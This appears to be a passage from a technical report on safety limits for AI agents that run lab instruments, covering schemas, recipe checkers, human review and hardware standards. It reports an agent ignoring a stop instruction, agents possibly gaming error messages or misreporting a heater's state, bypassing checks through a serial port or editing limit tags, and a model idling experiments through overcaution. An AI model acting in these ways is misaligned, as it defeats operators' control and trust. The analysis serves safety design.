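In *An optically-heated atomic source for compact ion trap vacuum systems*, Gao, Hughes and colleagues (2020) explain that a newly filled oven needs a short burst at around 430 °C to break the oxide crust on the calcium. This can release enough vapour to coat the trap's electrodes and cause "significant and irreparable damage", so the team fitted a shutter between the oven and the trap. Replacing a damaged trap means opening the vacuum chamber.

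The Duke oven runs from an ordinary power supply on a separate cable, outside ARTIQ, so its current would never appear in the simulator's list and the filter couldn't limit it. The team therefore gave the agent no connection to the power supply.

The other device lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, where it reacts with a calcium ion to make the molecule. In their 2022 experiments, the group did this by raising the pressure to about 250 times its usual level. In *Experimental evidence for dipole-phonon quantum logic*, Qi, Reed and colleagues (2024) explain that they close the valve once one of the two calcium ions has reacted. If it stays open too long, the other ion may react too, and the experiment needs that ion for cooling and for reading results.

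So the right moment to close the valve depends on a measurement, and the simulator can't check a script that waits for one. A fixed time limit would work poorly because a single ion reacts at a random moment. The simulator's list includes the doser but not the oven. The operator has marked the doser's valve and high-voltage line as forbidden, so the filter rejects any script that uses them.

The laboratory loses little by withholding both devices from the agent, since a person needs them only to load new ions and the agent can then calibrate without them. Listing the doser as forbidden has the added benefit that any attempt to use it leaves a record. The oven is protected only until someone connects its power supply to the agent, perhaps to automate reloading at night. A current limit set on the power supply itself would still work after that change, and would also protect the oven if an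 operator typed 20 amperes instead of 2.0.

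## Systems that give the model fixed commands instead of free code

The Duke agent can write almost any ARTIQ script, so its filter has to predict what each script would do. The opposite design gives the model a list of commands that people have written and reviewed. The model picks a command and fills in the arguments, and ordinary code checks them before anything reaches the hardware. APEXA and EAA already do this for single motor moves. Three systems from 2026 use this design for electron microscopy, thin-film coating and self-driving laboratories.

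### One heating command as a schema

A schema is a machine-readable description of the commands a model may use, with the type and range of each argument. Every MCP tool comes with one. A heating command could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "heat_to",
  "description": "Start heating the stage. Returns a job number.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "target_c": {"type": "number", "minimum": 20, "maximum": 300},
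      "ramp_c_per_min": {"type": "number",
                         "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 10}
    },
    "required": ["target_c", "ramp_c_per_min"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The ramp rate is a mandatory parameter with a maximum of 10 °C per minute. Four calls show how the server uses the schema:

| Arguments from the model | Result |
|---|---|
| `target_c: 250, ramp_c_per_min: 2` | The driver sets the ramp rate, then the set-point |
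| `target_c: 250, ramp_c_per_min: 100` | Error: the ramp rate is above 10 |
| `target_c: 250` | Error: the ramp rate is missing |
| `target_c: 250, ramp_c_per_min: 2, hold_min: 30` | Error: there is no argument called `hold_min` |

Only the first call reaches the stage. The last error comes from the line `"additionalProperties": false`. Without that line, the server might ignore the hold time, and the model would proceed as if the stage were going to hold for half an hour.

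According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers must validate all inputs, and the chat program should pass errors such as an out-of-range value back to the model so it can try again. After the second call, the model might retry with 10, the highest rate that passes, and after the third it might make up a rate.

The July 2026 version of the protocol offers a way to avoid this by letting a server answer a call with a request for more information, which the chat program shows as a form. If the designer removes the ramp rate from the model's arguments and has the server request it, the scientist can supply the number, provided the chat program doesn't let the model fill in the form.

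Schemas can now also contain conditional rules, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. One command could allow 10 °C per minute for a metal sample and 2 °C per minute for glass, although the model would still have to specify the right material.

The server has to check each value against the schema, because publishing a maximum there doesn't enforce it. The scientific software platform nanoHUB advises developers to repeat critical checks inside the code that carries out the command. The second check covers calls that reach this code by another route.

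### An electron microscope with 30 commands

*Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes NUANCE-MCP, which gives a model 30 commands for an electron microscope, including commands to tilt the stage, insert a detector and take an image. The schema limits the tilt to between −80 and 80 degrees and the exposure to between a millisecond and a minute. When a user asked for a tilt of 95 degrees, the model sent that value and the server rejected it. The model then reported the error and suggested an angle within the range.

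The developers call this "bounded execution" and explicitly not safety. They treat it as the lowest of four layers:

| Layer | Example | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Rejects a tilt of 95 degrees | NUANCE-MCP |
| Hardware interlocks | A limit switch stops the stage | The microscope |
| Operator approval | A person confirms a high-risk action | The laboratory |
| Facility policy | Rules on who may use the microscope, and for how long | The facility |

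Suppose someone has loaded a bulky sample holder that would touch the microscope's lens at a tilt of 40 degrees. A command to tilt to 60 degrees would pass the schema, and a limit switch set for the usual holder wouldn't stop the move. An operator who remembered which holder was loaded could refuse it.

NUANCE-MCP passed all 120 of its tests that don't involve a language model. Of these, 22 covered the schema, 32 the simulated microscope, 38 the routing of commands, 15 long jobs and 13 the link to the manufacturer's software. Another 15 tests used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, running on a local computer. Between 12 and 15 of these tests passed, depending on the run.

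The failures occurred because the model sometimes changed the order of steps. A schema can't catch this, since each call is valid on its own. On a real microscope, the order might matter a lot, for example if a detector has to retract before the stage tilts. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but dos Reis and Dravid point out that many facilities forbid connecting the instrument's computer to the internet, which rules out cloud models.

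NUANCE-MCP also has six "skills", which are written procedures that give the model the steps of common experiments in order. The model still makes each call itself, so it can get the order wrong. A single command that ran the whole procedure would prevent that but would be somewhat less flexible.

All the tests used a simulator. Molecular Foundry (2026), a Berkeley Lab facility, describes TEM Agent, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 chains predefined actions on laboratory hardware through MCP. In their comparison, dos Reis and Dravid say TEM Agent was tested on a real instrument, but they found no report of schema validation. Neither system therefore has a published test of schema limits on a working microscope.

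### Start, status, result, stop

At 2 °C per minute, the heating command takes almost two hours, which is too long to keep a connection open. NUANCE-MCP handles long jobs with four commands. *Start* returns at once, *status* reports progress, *result* fetches the data and *stop* ends the job. All five job types in the published system are image analyses, so stopping one doesn't affect the hardware.

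A heater could use the same four commands, but the designer would first have to decide which safe state *stop* leads to. *Start* would be non-blocking, so the measurement command should fail unless the heating job has passed its settling check.

MCP has a similar feature called tasks. It was experimental in November 2025 and became an official extension in the July 2026 version, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026). Its cancel request is a poor choice for stopping hardware. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes cancellation as "cooperative", meaning the server acknowledges the request but doesn't have to stop the work. A model could cancel a heating task, receive the acknowledgement and tell the user the heater is off while it is still on. A separate stop command with a documented effect, followed by a reading from the heater, would be safer.

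### Making X-ray mirrors by sputtering

Magnetron sputtering coats a surface with a thin film in a vacuum chamber. A power supply turns a low-pressure gas, usually argon, into a plasma. Ions from the plasma hit a plate of the coating material, called the target, and knock out atoms that land on the sample. Magnets keep the plasma close to the target. The film's thickness is roughly the deposition rate multiplied by the time.

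In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, an agent used this process to make mirrors from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, with each pair meant to be 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 for the first run and Claude Fable 5.1 after that.

The agent's tool server had 17 tools in three permission levels. Twelve only read information; four checked, uploaded, started and aborted recipes; and one controlled devices directly. The agent had access to the first two levels. The machine's control application checked the permission level of every call and enforced the interlocks.

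A recipe is a short program in the machine's own language. It can contain loops and waits but can use only commands the machine supports, so this design lies between fixed commands and free code.

The first two mirrors failed because carbon was depositing roughly 30% faster than the laboratory's records showed, which made their layer pairs about 20% too thick. After receiving the measurements, the agent changed the layer times, and the next two mirrors were off by 2.26% and 0.79%, within the 3% limit the team had set in advance. The machine's checks had passed the first recipe because it contained nothing invalid. They also allowed one recipe to run to the end with no sample in the holder.

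The team listed 16 defects in the system, some of which would matter on any machine with fixed commands. The recipe checker didn't check the names of power-supply settings, so a wrong name caused a failure only during the run. The direct device command accepted arguments in one wrong format and discarded them without an error, so a power supply appeared to the caller to be on when it was off.

Before the experiments in the chamber, the lead researcher also noticed that the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the machine's configuration file. Any recipe written from that file would have passed every check and opened the wrong valve. The simulator used the same file, so simulated runs could not have revealed the mistake.

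### Ramp limits that were only policy

The mirror team lists several rules as "project policy rather than machine interlocks", including limits on how fast the power to a target may change, how thick a film may be and how long a run may last. The operator applies these rules from a written document, and the control application would not stop the agent from breaking them.

The ramp rate matters because most of the power delivered to a target turns into heat. Angstrom Engineering's *Sputter Deposition*, an equipment maker's guide, recommends taking three to five minutes to reach full power. It recommends ramping down over the same time, or over seven to ten minutes for fragile targets, because cutting power too quickly can damage the target through thermal shock. Too much power can crack a target or detach it from its backing plate, and melted bonding metal can leak into the magnetron and short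 it out.

The mirror paper doesn't give its ramp limits, but another laboratory's procedure shows how easily a recipe could break such a limit. AggieFab's *Lesker PVD 75 DC Metal Sputter* (2023), from Texas A&M University, suggests 2 watts per second for titanium and 5 for aluminium. Its example recipe contains these steps:

1. Light the plasma at 50 W.
2. Set the ramp rate to 2 W per second.
3. Set the power to 400 W.
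4. Wait for the power to pass 380 W, for at most 200 seconds.

The ramp takes 350 / 2 = 175 seconds. If an agent left out the second step, the power supply would presumably keep its stored ramp rate. After an aluminium run, a titanium target would then reach full power in 70 seconds. If the supply had no ramp rate stored, the power might jump to 400 W at once. The last step would not detect either fault, because it only checks for a ramp that is too slow.

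An agent could also damage a target by being too cautious. On the mirror machine, an abort starts a shutdown that takes about 30 seconds. If this shutdown cuts the power completely, it does so at least six times faster than Angstrom Engineering recommends. Aborting after every minor fault would then expose the target to repeated thermal shock. The mirror agent instead retried after the same pressure fault in five runs, and the retry worked every time.

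A mistake in a layer time would have slower effects. The agent calculated 133.4 seconds for each carbon layer. If it had written 1,334 seconds, the 30 pairs would have taken 11.4 hours instead of 82 minutes, and the mirror would have contained about 2 micrometres of carbon, ten times the intended amount. Thick films tend to peel and can shed flakes into the chamber, and the target would have worn down ten times as much as planned. An operator would probably notice the long run time during the day, but perhaps not overnight.

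A maximum run time would be easier to enforce than a maximum thickness. A program that checks thickness has to multiply the time by the deposition rate, and with the laboratory's outdated carbon rate, the recipe for the first two mirrors would have appeared exactly right. The recipe checker could enforce a run time limit without any calibration by adding up the layer times and the longest permitted waits before the run starts.

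Some evidence also suggests that agents don't always follow written rules. The mirror agent had instructions to stop if the control application rejected an upload because it was in local mode. Instead, the agent kept checking whether the mode had changed, until the supervising program ended the session. This did no harm, but a ramp limit in the same instructions would also have worked only if the agent followed it. In the APEXA tests, 7.5% of dangerous commands got through when prompts were the only safeguard.

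Leaving the limits to the operator was reasonable for six supervised runs. For unattended runs, the ramp limit should be set in the power supply or the control application, with a separate value for each target material.

### PUDA and its reviewed drivers

PUDA (Physical Unified Device Architecture) applies fixed commands to whole laboratories (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Agents write protocols, which are lists of steps with their arguments, but only reviewed driver methods operate the hardware. Each method does one small thing, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume. PUDA checks that every command exists, no input is missing, and the types and ranges are valid.

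An agent can't change a driver during an experiment. It can help improve one between experiments, but other agents can't use the new code until it passes review. This is a good compromise because agents are often useful for fixing drivers, but the middle of a run is a bad time to test the changes.

PUDA generates its list of commands from the public methods in each driver, so if a programmer forgets to make a test method private, every agent can call it. The reviewer should therefore read the generated list as well as the code.

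A larger weakness is that PUDA works through a computer terminal and suits coding agents such as Claude Code, which can also write and run their own programs. In the simplest set-up, the agent and the drivers share one computer, so the agent could bypass PUDA's checks by opening the instrument's serial port from its own Python script. For routine work, Ren and colleagues recommend running the drivers on separate computers close to the instruments. The laboratory also has to block the agent's access to those computers. The mirror team avoided the problem by giving its agent no terminal, file or web tools.

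Several laboratories already use PUDA for sample handling, materials synthesis and device measurements. Ren and colleagues give no error rates, and their simulator is still being planned. They leave device-specific limits to the drivers, interlocks and human review, so PUDA protects an instrument only as well as its driver does.

### Fixed commands or free code

Fixed commands make some mistakes impossible. In the *EnvTrace* tests, a model ruined a map scan by confusing relative and absolute moves. If the designer offers only absolute moves, no model can make that mistake. Fixed commands are also easier to test. For `heat_to`, a few dozen tests can cover values at and just beyond each limit, missing arguments, and text in place of numbers. The results hold for any model, whereas the Duke filter has to examine each new script.

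Exhaustive testing works only for single calls, though. With 30 commands, there are 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible sequences of five, before counting arguments. Some of these sequences will be harmful even though every call is valid. One of PUDA's examples is an agent that dispenses liquid, reads the weight and adjusts the next volume until it reaches a target. If the balance sticks, the agent will keep dispensing. Each 1 ml dose is within the limit, but the 21st overflows a 20 ml vial. On the AggieFab machine, two of the sputtering sources share a power supply and must never run together, although a recipe may use either one.

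Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LAP* that MCP schemas can't express an instrument's state, the need for exclusive access or the danger of an irreversible step. They propose a protocol that can, but it exists only as a design. For now, the code behind a command can handle many of these cases. For example, a dispensing command can keep a running total for each vial, and a command that starts one sputtering source can first check that the other is off.

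The main argument for free code is that fixed commands block procedures nobody planned for. At Duke, the agent shortened a cooling sequence by using two lasers at the same time. With a fixed `cool_ion` command, it could only have changed the duration. Someone would have had to write and review a new command first, and a team with three days of beam time may not wait. The team may be tempted to add a command that runs any Python code instead, but this would remove the protection that the fixed commands provide.

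Free code has another advantage if a filter checks the whole script before it runs, as at Duke. Any refusal then comes before the experiment starts, rather than halfway through, when the sample may be hot and the shutter open.

The choice between fixed commands and free code should probably depend on what a bad command could destroy. Heaters, motors and high-voltage supplies need few new procedures and can do expensive damage, so fixed commands suit them well. Laser pulse sequences change constantly, and a bad one usually ruins only data, so free code with a simulator makes more sense for them.

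For much of the work in between, a small recipe language like the one on the sputtering machine may be the best option. The agent can arrange known commands in a new order, and the checker can examine the whole recipe before it runs. The mirror agent had no direct control of the devices, so it wrote short test recipes to find a fault.

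## Human review of generated protocols

Most of these systems also rely on a person. VISION's users confirm each script before it runs, and EAA requires approval by default before its agent runs Python. The operator of the mirror-coating machine applied the ramp limits from a written document. AutoLabs, a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), provides the most detailed test of how much a reviewer catches.

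### From a chemist's request to the robot's steps

AutoLabs writes instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that fills racks of vials, then caps, heats and stirs them. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks preparing an experiment for the robot because neither knows the other's field well.

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among a supervising agent and five others, all running on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The five agents clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, choose processing steps such as heating, and write the final list. Another agent then checks the list, and ordinary code turns it into the robot's file.

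In the 2025 preprint *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues print the full prompt, which tells the model to keep temperatures between 25 and 180 °C and stirring at or below 700 rpm. No schema enforces these limits. They acknowledge that a prompt can't guarantee compliance, and they call the user's check before the run "critical".

### What the scores measure

The team wrote reference protocols for five experiments, ranging from a set of calibration samples (6 steps) to a synthesis on two plates (21 steps). They ran each of 20 versions of the system ten times on each experiment. A program answered every question from the agents with "Please use your best judgment and proceed".

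One score, F1, compares the generated steps with the reference:

F1 = 2 × matching steps / (2 × matching steps + extra steps + missing steps)

The other score, besides F1, is the typical error in the chemical amounts divided by the range of the correct amounts. The best versions averaged about 0.87 for F1 and 0.03 for the amount error.

Neither score measures how much a missing step matters. The third experiment heats 48 vials at 60 °C overnight, and its reference protocol has 17 steps. A protocol that left out only the two stirring steps (start at 700 rpm, stop at the end) would never stir the reaction. Its F1 would still be 30/32, or 0.94, with an amount error of zero, which is better than the best average.

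Panapitiya and colleagues also counted missing settings separately, and found that about half of the temperature settings were missing when the request didn't mention cooling the plate to 25 °C afterwards. The reference protocols for those experiments have one heating step and one cooling step each, so the agents probably left out the cooling almost every time. They almost always included it when the request mentioned cooling. Without the cooling step, the heater would stay on after the protocol ended, as it does after the two-line heating script.

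### What the expert missed

Instead of using automatic replies, the team then had three data scientists and software engineers answer the agents' questions, and told them not to volunteer corrections. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the resulting protocols were worse than those produced with automatic replies, probably because some of the human answers were unclear.

A systems engineer, who was free to correct anything, improved both scores on most of the experiments. This engineer programs Big Kahuna, trains other users and had designed the five test experiments, so few laboratories could find a better-qualified reviewer. Some errors still got through:

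| Experiment | Error that the engineer missed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis on one plate | No stir-rate commands | The vials react without stirring |
| Synthesis on two plates | Caps and stir rates not set on the correct plates | Vials may heat to 80 °C without caps |
| Timed synthesis | A stir rate of 0 and an unnecessary delay | Poor mixing, possibly wrong reaction times |

Accounts differ on whether the expert caught the delay. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists a delay that disabled the timed experiment among the errors the expert missed. Panapitiya and colleagues write in the preprint that the engineer found a delay that made the timers ineffective, and that AutoLabs removed it on request. They also list a "superfluous delay step" among the missed errors, so there may have been two delays.

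A delay like this is easy to underestimate. In the timed experiment, the robot moves vials to a hot plate and takes them back after 15, 30, 60, 90, 120 or 150 minutes. If the protocol contains a 150-minute delay between the two moves, every vial stays hot for at least 150 minutes, but the labels would still show six different reaction times.

These results come from one reviewer and mostly from protocols on paper. Rock-Torcivia reports that the robot fully ran only two of the five experiments.

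### Why omissions are harder to see than wrong values

Here is the end of a protocol for the third experiment, in AutoLabs' format but without the list of vials:

```
Set Cap in Plate 1
Set HeatingTemp to 60 degC in Plate 1
Set Delay to 480 min in Plate 1
Set HeatingTemp to 25 degC in Plate 1
```

Every line of the protocol is correct, but the stirring step is missing. If the protocol set the temperature to 600 °C, the reviewer could compare that number with the request or the robot's range, but to notice a missing line, the reviewer has to remember everything that should be there. Comparing the protocol with the request wouldn't help, because the request never mentions stirring. The protocol also contains 192 volumes to check, four for each of the 48 vials, and these take most of the reviewer's attention.

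Some wrong values are almost as hard to spot. A stir rate of 0 looks normal because correct protocols end with one.

AutoLabs had a similar gap in its own checks. It prompts the model with seven "guided" checks, each for one kind of error, such as wrong units or the wrong plate size. One tests whether heating and stirring steps have long enough delays, but none tests whether a heated plate should also be stirred. The guided checks still improved the steps overall. A single open-ended review was better at correcting amounts but tended to split the water into more additions than necessary.

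The engineer did catch one omission in the third experiment. AutoLabs had left density out of its calculations, as stated in its output table, and the engineer had it recalculate the volumes.

A mandatory parameter would make the missing stir rate just as visible. In AutoLabs, stirring is a separate step, so a heating step is valid without it. A combined command could require both:

```python
def heat_plate(plate, *, target_c, minutes, stir_rpm, end_c):
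    ...

heat_plate("Plate 1", target_c=60, minutes=480, end_c=25)
# TypeError: missing argument 'stir_rpm'
```

This call fails before the robot receives anything. The final temperature is mandatory too, so the model can't leave out the cooling step. It might still write `stir_rpm=0` to clear the error, but the reviewer would see a zero next to a heating command and could question it. The combined command wouldn't catch a cap on the wrong plate. Catching that requires a rule that blocks heating an uncapped plate, which the prompt already includes as an instruction to the model.

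### Adding earlier procedures to the prompt

Another way to reduce omissions is to show the model how people ran similar experiments, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Panapitiya and colleagues gave the agent that clarifies the request three validated procedures from earlier work. They tried this with two versions of the system:

| Version | Change in F1 | Change in F1 for settings only | Amount error |
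|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents, no tools or checks | +0.044 | +0.036 | About the same |
| Several agents, calculation tools and guided checks | −0.024 | +0.002 | Worse by 0.028 |

The settings for the timed experiment improved most clearly, perhaps because the examples showed the model how to use the timers. The team suggests that the retrieved text sometimes added irrelevant or conflicting instructions.

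Retrieval could also hide an omission from the reviewer. If the model fills in a missing stir rate or temperature from an old procedure, the protocol looks complete, but the value was chosen for a different sample. A system that uses retrieval should mark copied values on the review screen and name the procedure they came from.

### Reviewers without the expertise or the time

Kitchin recommends that users inspect generated code, but points out that they may lack the expertise and that the code can run only when they are available. He also warns that inspection may be impractical for very long code or hundreds of calls.

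The first limit is a particular problem for AutoLabs, which is meant to help scientists who don't know the robot. They can check the chemistry but are the least likely to notice a missing robot command. PNNL's engineer describes experts guiding the strategy while the agent handles the details. The errors in the table were all in the details, so under that arrangement the laboratory would need another way to check them.

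The second limit matters most overnight. If a robot needs approval at 2 a.m., it either waits with a hot sample or wakes a reviewer who will probably not read the request carefully.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each, an effect known as approval fatigue.

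A 93% approval rate does not show how often reviewers make mistakes, because even a perfect reviewer would approve most requests if most were harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and a user approves 930. The 70 refusals might include all ten dangerous requests or none of them.

The figure doesn't apply directly to a laboratory, either. A scientist who approves five motor moves a day may read each one more carefully than a programmer reads the fiftieth file edit. But a chemist may not know what a process variable does, while most Claude Code users can understand the commands they approve.

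The figure shows that a record of approvals doesn't prove that anyone was checking. A laboratory could test its reviewers by occasionally inserting faulty requests during simulated runs and counting how many they refuse.

Anthropic's main response was to restrict what the agent could reach, so that it needed to ask for permission less often. Permission prompts fell by 84% with a sandbox that let Claude Code write only inside its working folder and blocked network access by default. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often. In a laboratory, an interruption would often come too late to stop a fast-moving stage.

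### Approving the limits of a campaign

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea at the University of Toronto by connecting an agent to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. Chemists prepared 28 small samples by hand, mostly to compare six oxidants for making a dye. The agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted the results and decided which samples to repeat.

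| Operation | Authorization |
|---|---|
| Read project records, analyse data, draft a form | None beyond access to the project |
| Register a plate or run a single injection | A person has switched on "Agent execution" |
| Start a campaign | A person approves its objective, metric, method, injection volume, budget and permitted samples |
| Run an injection within the campaign | No further approval, but software checks each request |
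| Approve a campaign, exceed its budget, delete records | Not available to the agent |

The agent drafts the campaign limits from the researcher's request, so a person still has to review generated text. But this text is much shorter than a protocol and always covers the same few items, so a missing item is easier to notice.

The agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results during the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, which lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. If each injection had needed approval, somebody would have had to respond 13 times in that period or leave the instrument idle.

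During the trial, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. It stopped one injection because the researcher hadn't yet enabled execution. The others were duplicate requests, conflicts over who was using the instrument, a full queue and attempts to create a campaign that already existed. None involved a forbidden method, a sample outside the list or an exhausted budget. The agent therefore stayed within those limits, so the trial didn't test whether the software would enforce them.

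People caused the most interesting failure by changing an approved limit outside the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign record. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original budget would have been enough. A system like this needs a quick way to change limits within the approval process, or people will bypass it.

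The budget also did not count 12 injections made outside the campaign, 11 of them before approval. Including these, the total was 32, more than even the raised limit. That did no harm here, but a budget meant to protect a scarce sample or a delicate part would have to count every use.

Liu and colleagues didn't test the emergency stop in the physical trial. The stop is designed to block new requests but let the current injection finish, so it wouldn't meet the ISO definition of an emergency stop. Their checks also don't screen experiments for chemical hazards.

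### Actions, plans and limits

| | Each action | A plan | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person reads | One command | All the steps | The permitted range of actions |
| When the person is needed | Throughout the run | Before each run | Before a campaign, and when the limits change |
| What happens to a missing step | No prompt appears | A careful reader may notice | Software can refuse to continue, if a rule requires the step |
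| Main weakness | Approval fatigue | Long plans hide omissions | One wrong limit affects every action |

Approving each action is the worst way to catch an omission. For the two-line heating script, the first prompt would show "set temperature to 250 °C", which is what the user requested. The reviewer would never see a prompt about the missing ramp rate, because the script has no command to set it.

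Someone who reads the whole plan may notice a problem. Plan approval suits a new procedure that will run once, provided the plan is short and the reader knows the instrument. If the agent changes the plan after seeing a result, the revised plan needs a new approval.

Approving limits works better for long, repetitive work. An expert can set them during working hours, and software applies them to every command, including those sent at night. But the limits have to cover whatever could cause damage. Without a maximum ramp rate, a limit of 20 heating runs wouldn't protect a glass plate.

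A laboratory can use limits for routine work, have a person read the plan for a new procedure, and reserve individual approval for rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as turning off the field that holds the ions at Duke. When a person reviews a plan, the screen should also list the settings that the protocol does not specify, with entries such as "stir rate: not set", so that the reviewer can question them.

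## Writing a device's limits in machine-readable form

Every check described so far compares a command with a number that somebody has to supply. At Duke, the ARTIQ operator wrote the bounds by hand. Three projects from 2026 propose alternatives. The Model Hardware Standard stores limits with the device's driver, LabGuard extracts them from written laboratory rules, and *Safe-SDL* calculates them from the state of the apparatus.

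### The Model Hardware Standard

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which it had begun with Janelia, a biomedical research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. An MHS driver reduces each instrument to a few basic operations, mainly reading and writing values, and describes the device in a standard format so that agents and other devices can find it on the network.

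The user adds information missing from the code by writing tags in plain language or by answering an agent's questions about the equipment. The driver then generates a reference file from the tags. The file lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

Suppose a scientist writes: "Samples here are usually glass. Don't heat them faster than 2 degrees a minute, and never go past 300." The resulting entry might look like this (the format is invented):

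```yaml
temperature: {unit: degC, maximum: 300}
ramp_rate: {unit: degC_per_min, maximum: 2}
```

The scientist never gave a temperature scale, so the one in the file is a guess. An instruction such as "heat fragile samples gently" would contain no number to enforce and could only serve as advice to the model. Anthropic's example of a tag, the weight of a robot arm, is also a fact for the model to reason from, not a limit. Whoever writes the tags should therefore read the generated file and check which entries software can enforce.

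An agent can reach the driver through MCP, the command line or code files. With code files, the agent writes a script that runs without the agent. Claude wrote such a script after learning to align a laser by moving it and watching the beam through a camera.

### Whether the driver enforces the limits

Anthropic says in its announcement that the reference file includes "what safety limits will be enforced" but doesn't specify what enforces them. QuEra, a company in the preview, writes in *Holding the Light* (2026) that MHS enforces a device's bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. QuEra (2026) adds in its press release that agents work within these limits "by default", which leaves open whether someone can switch them off.

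The first-hand accounts describe limits that the driver enforces, not just instructions to the model. This matters most for code files, because the driver still applies its limits when a finished script runs at night without a model to check that glass gets a slow ramp.

Outsiders couldn't check any of this at the launch. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an article on a technology company's site, reports that the specification was still not public on 29 August. It also describes the most relevant test so far. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created six faults in a system with a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robot arm: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved.

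The result is useful, but none of the six faults was a value outside its permitted range. The test also didn't cover what happens when someone presses the emergency stop during a move, only that the system won't start while the stop is active. Either way, a stop command sent through a driver can't replace an emergency stop circuit.

An agent may be able to control an instrument without going through its driver. Carnegie Mellon's plate reader had no programming interface, only a program with on-screen buttons. An agent that can use the computer running that program could presumably click the same buttons itself.

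eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no details on how MHS will authenticate agents, restrict their permissions, isolate networks, protect drivers from changes or log commands. These gaps also matter for accidents. An agent that can edit the tags could raise a limit to clear an error. And because devices are easy to find on the network, an agent may come across one that nobody meant it to use. In a pilot at Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera spotted bubbles in a tube, and the system searched the laboratory for other devices and proposed spinning the tube in a centrifuge. It asked a person first, but a laboratory shouldn't have to rely on that.

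### What the pilot projects measured

| Partner | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QuEra | Restore a laser's frequency after a disturbance | 695 successes in 700 trials |
| Genentech | Find good pipetting speeds for water and a protein solution | About 140 and 10 microlitres per second, which experts found reasonable |
| Carnegie Mellon | Measure how a response changes with dose | About three times faster than before |
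| Janelia | Combine seven microscope programs | Adding a camera takes minutes instead of days |
| University of Washington | Connect six instruments | Less than a week, including the drivers |

QuEra's trial is the best documented. A disturbed laser can settle at the wrong frequency and look stable there, so the recovery program reports success only if the laser is locked and a separate measurement shows the right wavelength. This is in effect a settling check with an independent sensor. The team caused seven kinds of disturbance 100 times each, without giving the program the cause. Recovery took between 0.9 and about 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. Five attempts failed, all from the same cause in the test rig, and the program never reported a false success. During the pilot the laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own, and the system recovered it every time.

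Claude wrote this program, but it runs without a model. In a second task, Claude itself tuned the feedback settings that hold the laser steady. It tried roughly 12,500 combinations, and the system reversed any that lost the lock. The laser had been dropping out 1.6 times an hour. In the 19-hour test that followed, it had no dropouts, compared with about 30 expected at the earlier rate.

These results are strong for speed and reliability, but they don't measure how much damage the limits prevented. QuEra doesn't report how many commands the driver refused, so the limits may have blocked hundreds of mistakes or none. Caution also caused delays. According to noze, Claude often waited for a person to confirm steps it considered slightly risky, leaving some experiments idle all night.

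### Who writes the limits

With MHS, either the manufacturer or the laboratory can write the limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor that restricts the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy robot arm. Forlini's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with manufacturers on products that come with MHS preinstalled.

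A manufacturer knows how hot its heater can safely get, and that number rarely changes. The staff who run the instrument know how much space there is around the detector, which changes whenever somebody moves equipment. Only the scientist knows what the sample can take, and that may change several times a day. If the manufacturer's file allows 600 °C, the staff have fitted a sensor that fails at 350 °C, and the sample decomposes at 260 °C, the driver should enforce the lowest of the three, minus a safety margin. A ready-made file would contain only the manufacturer's limit, so it would protect samples poorly, and its presence might discourage people from adding their own limits.

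### LabGuard: from written rules to running checks

Laboratories already have many of their rules in manuals and safety sheets. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a small language model to translate such rules into a fixed format. Their example is a rule for hydrochloric acid, "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations":

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
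| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

A second program turns each translated rule into a check. It uses the rule's type to select a ready-made function from a library and takes the function's settings from the other fields. If the translation is incomplete or the library has no suitable function, the program rejects the rule. During the experiment, the software runs the relevant checks before each robot action, then allows, changes or blocks the action. This stage doesn't use a language model.

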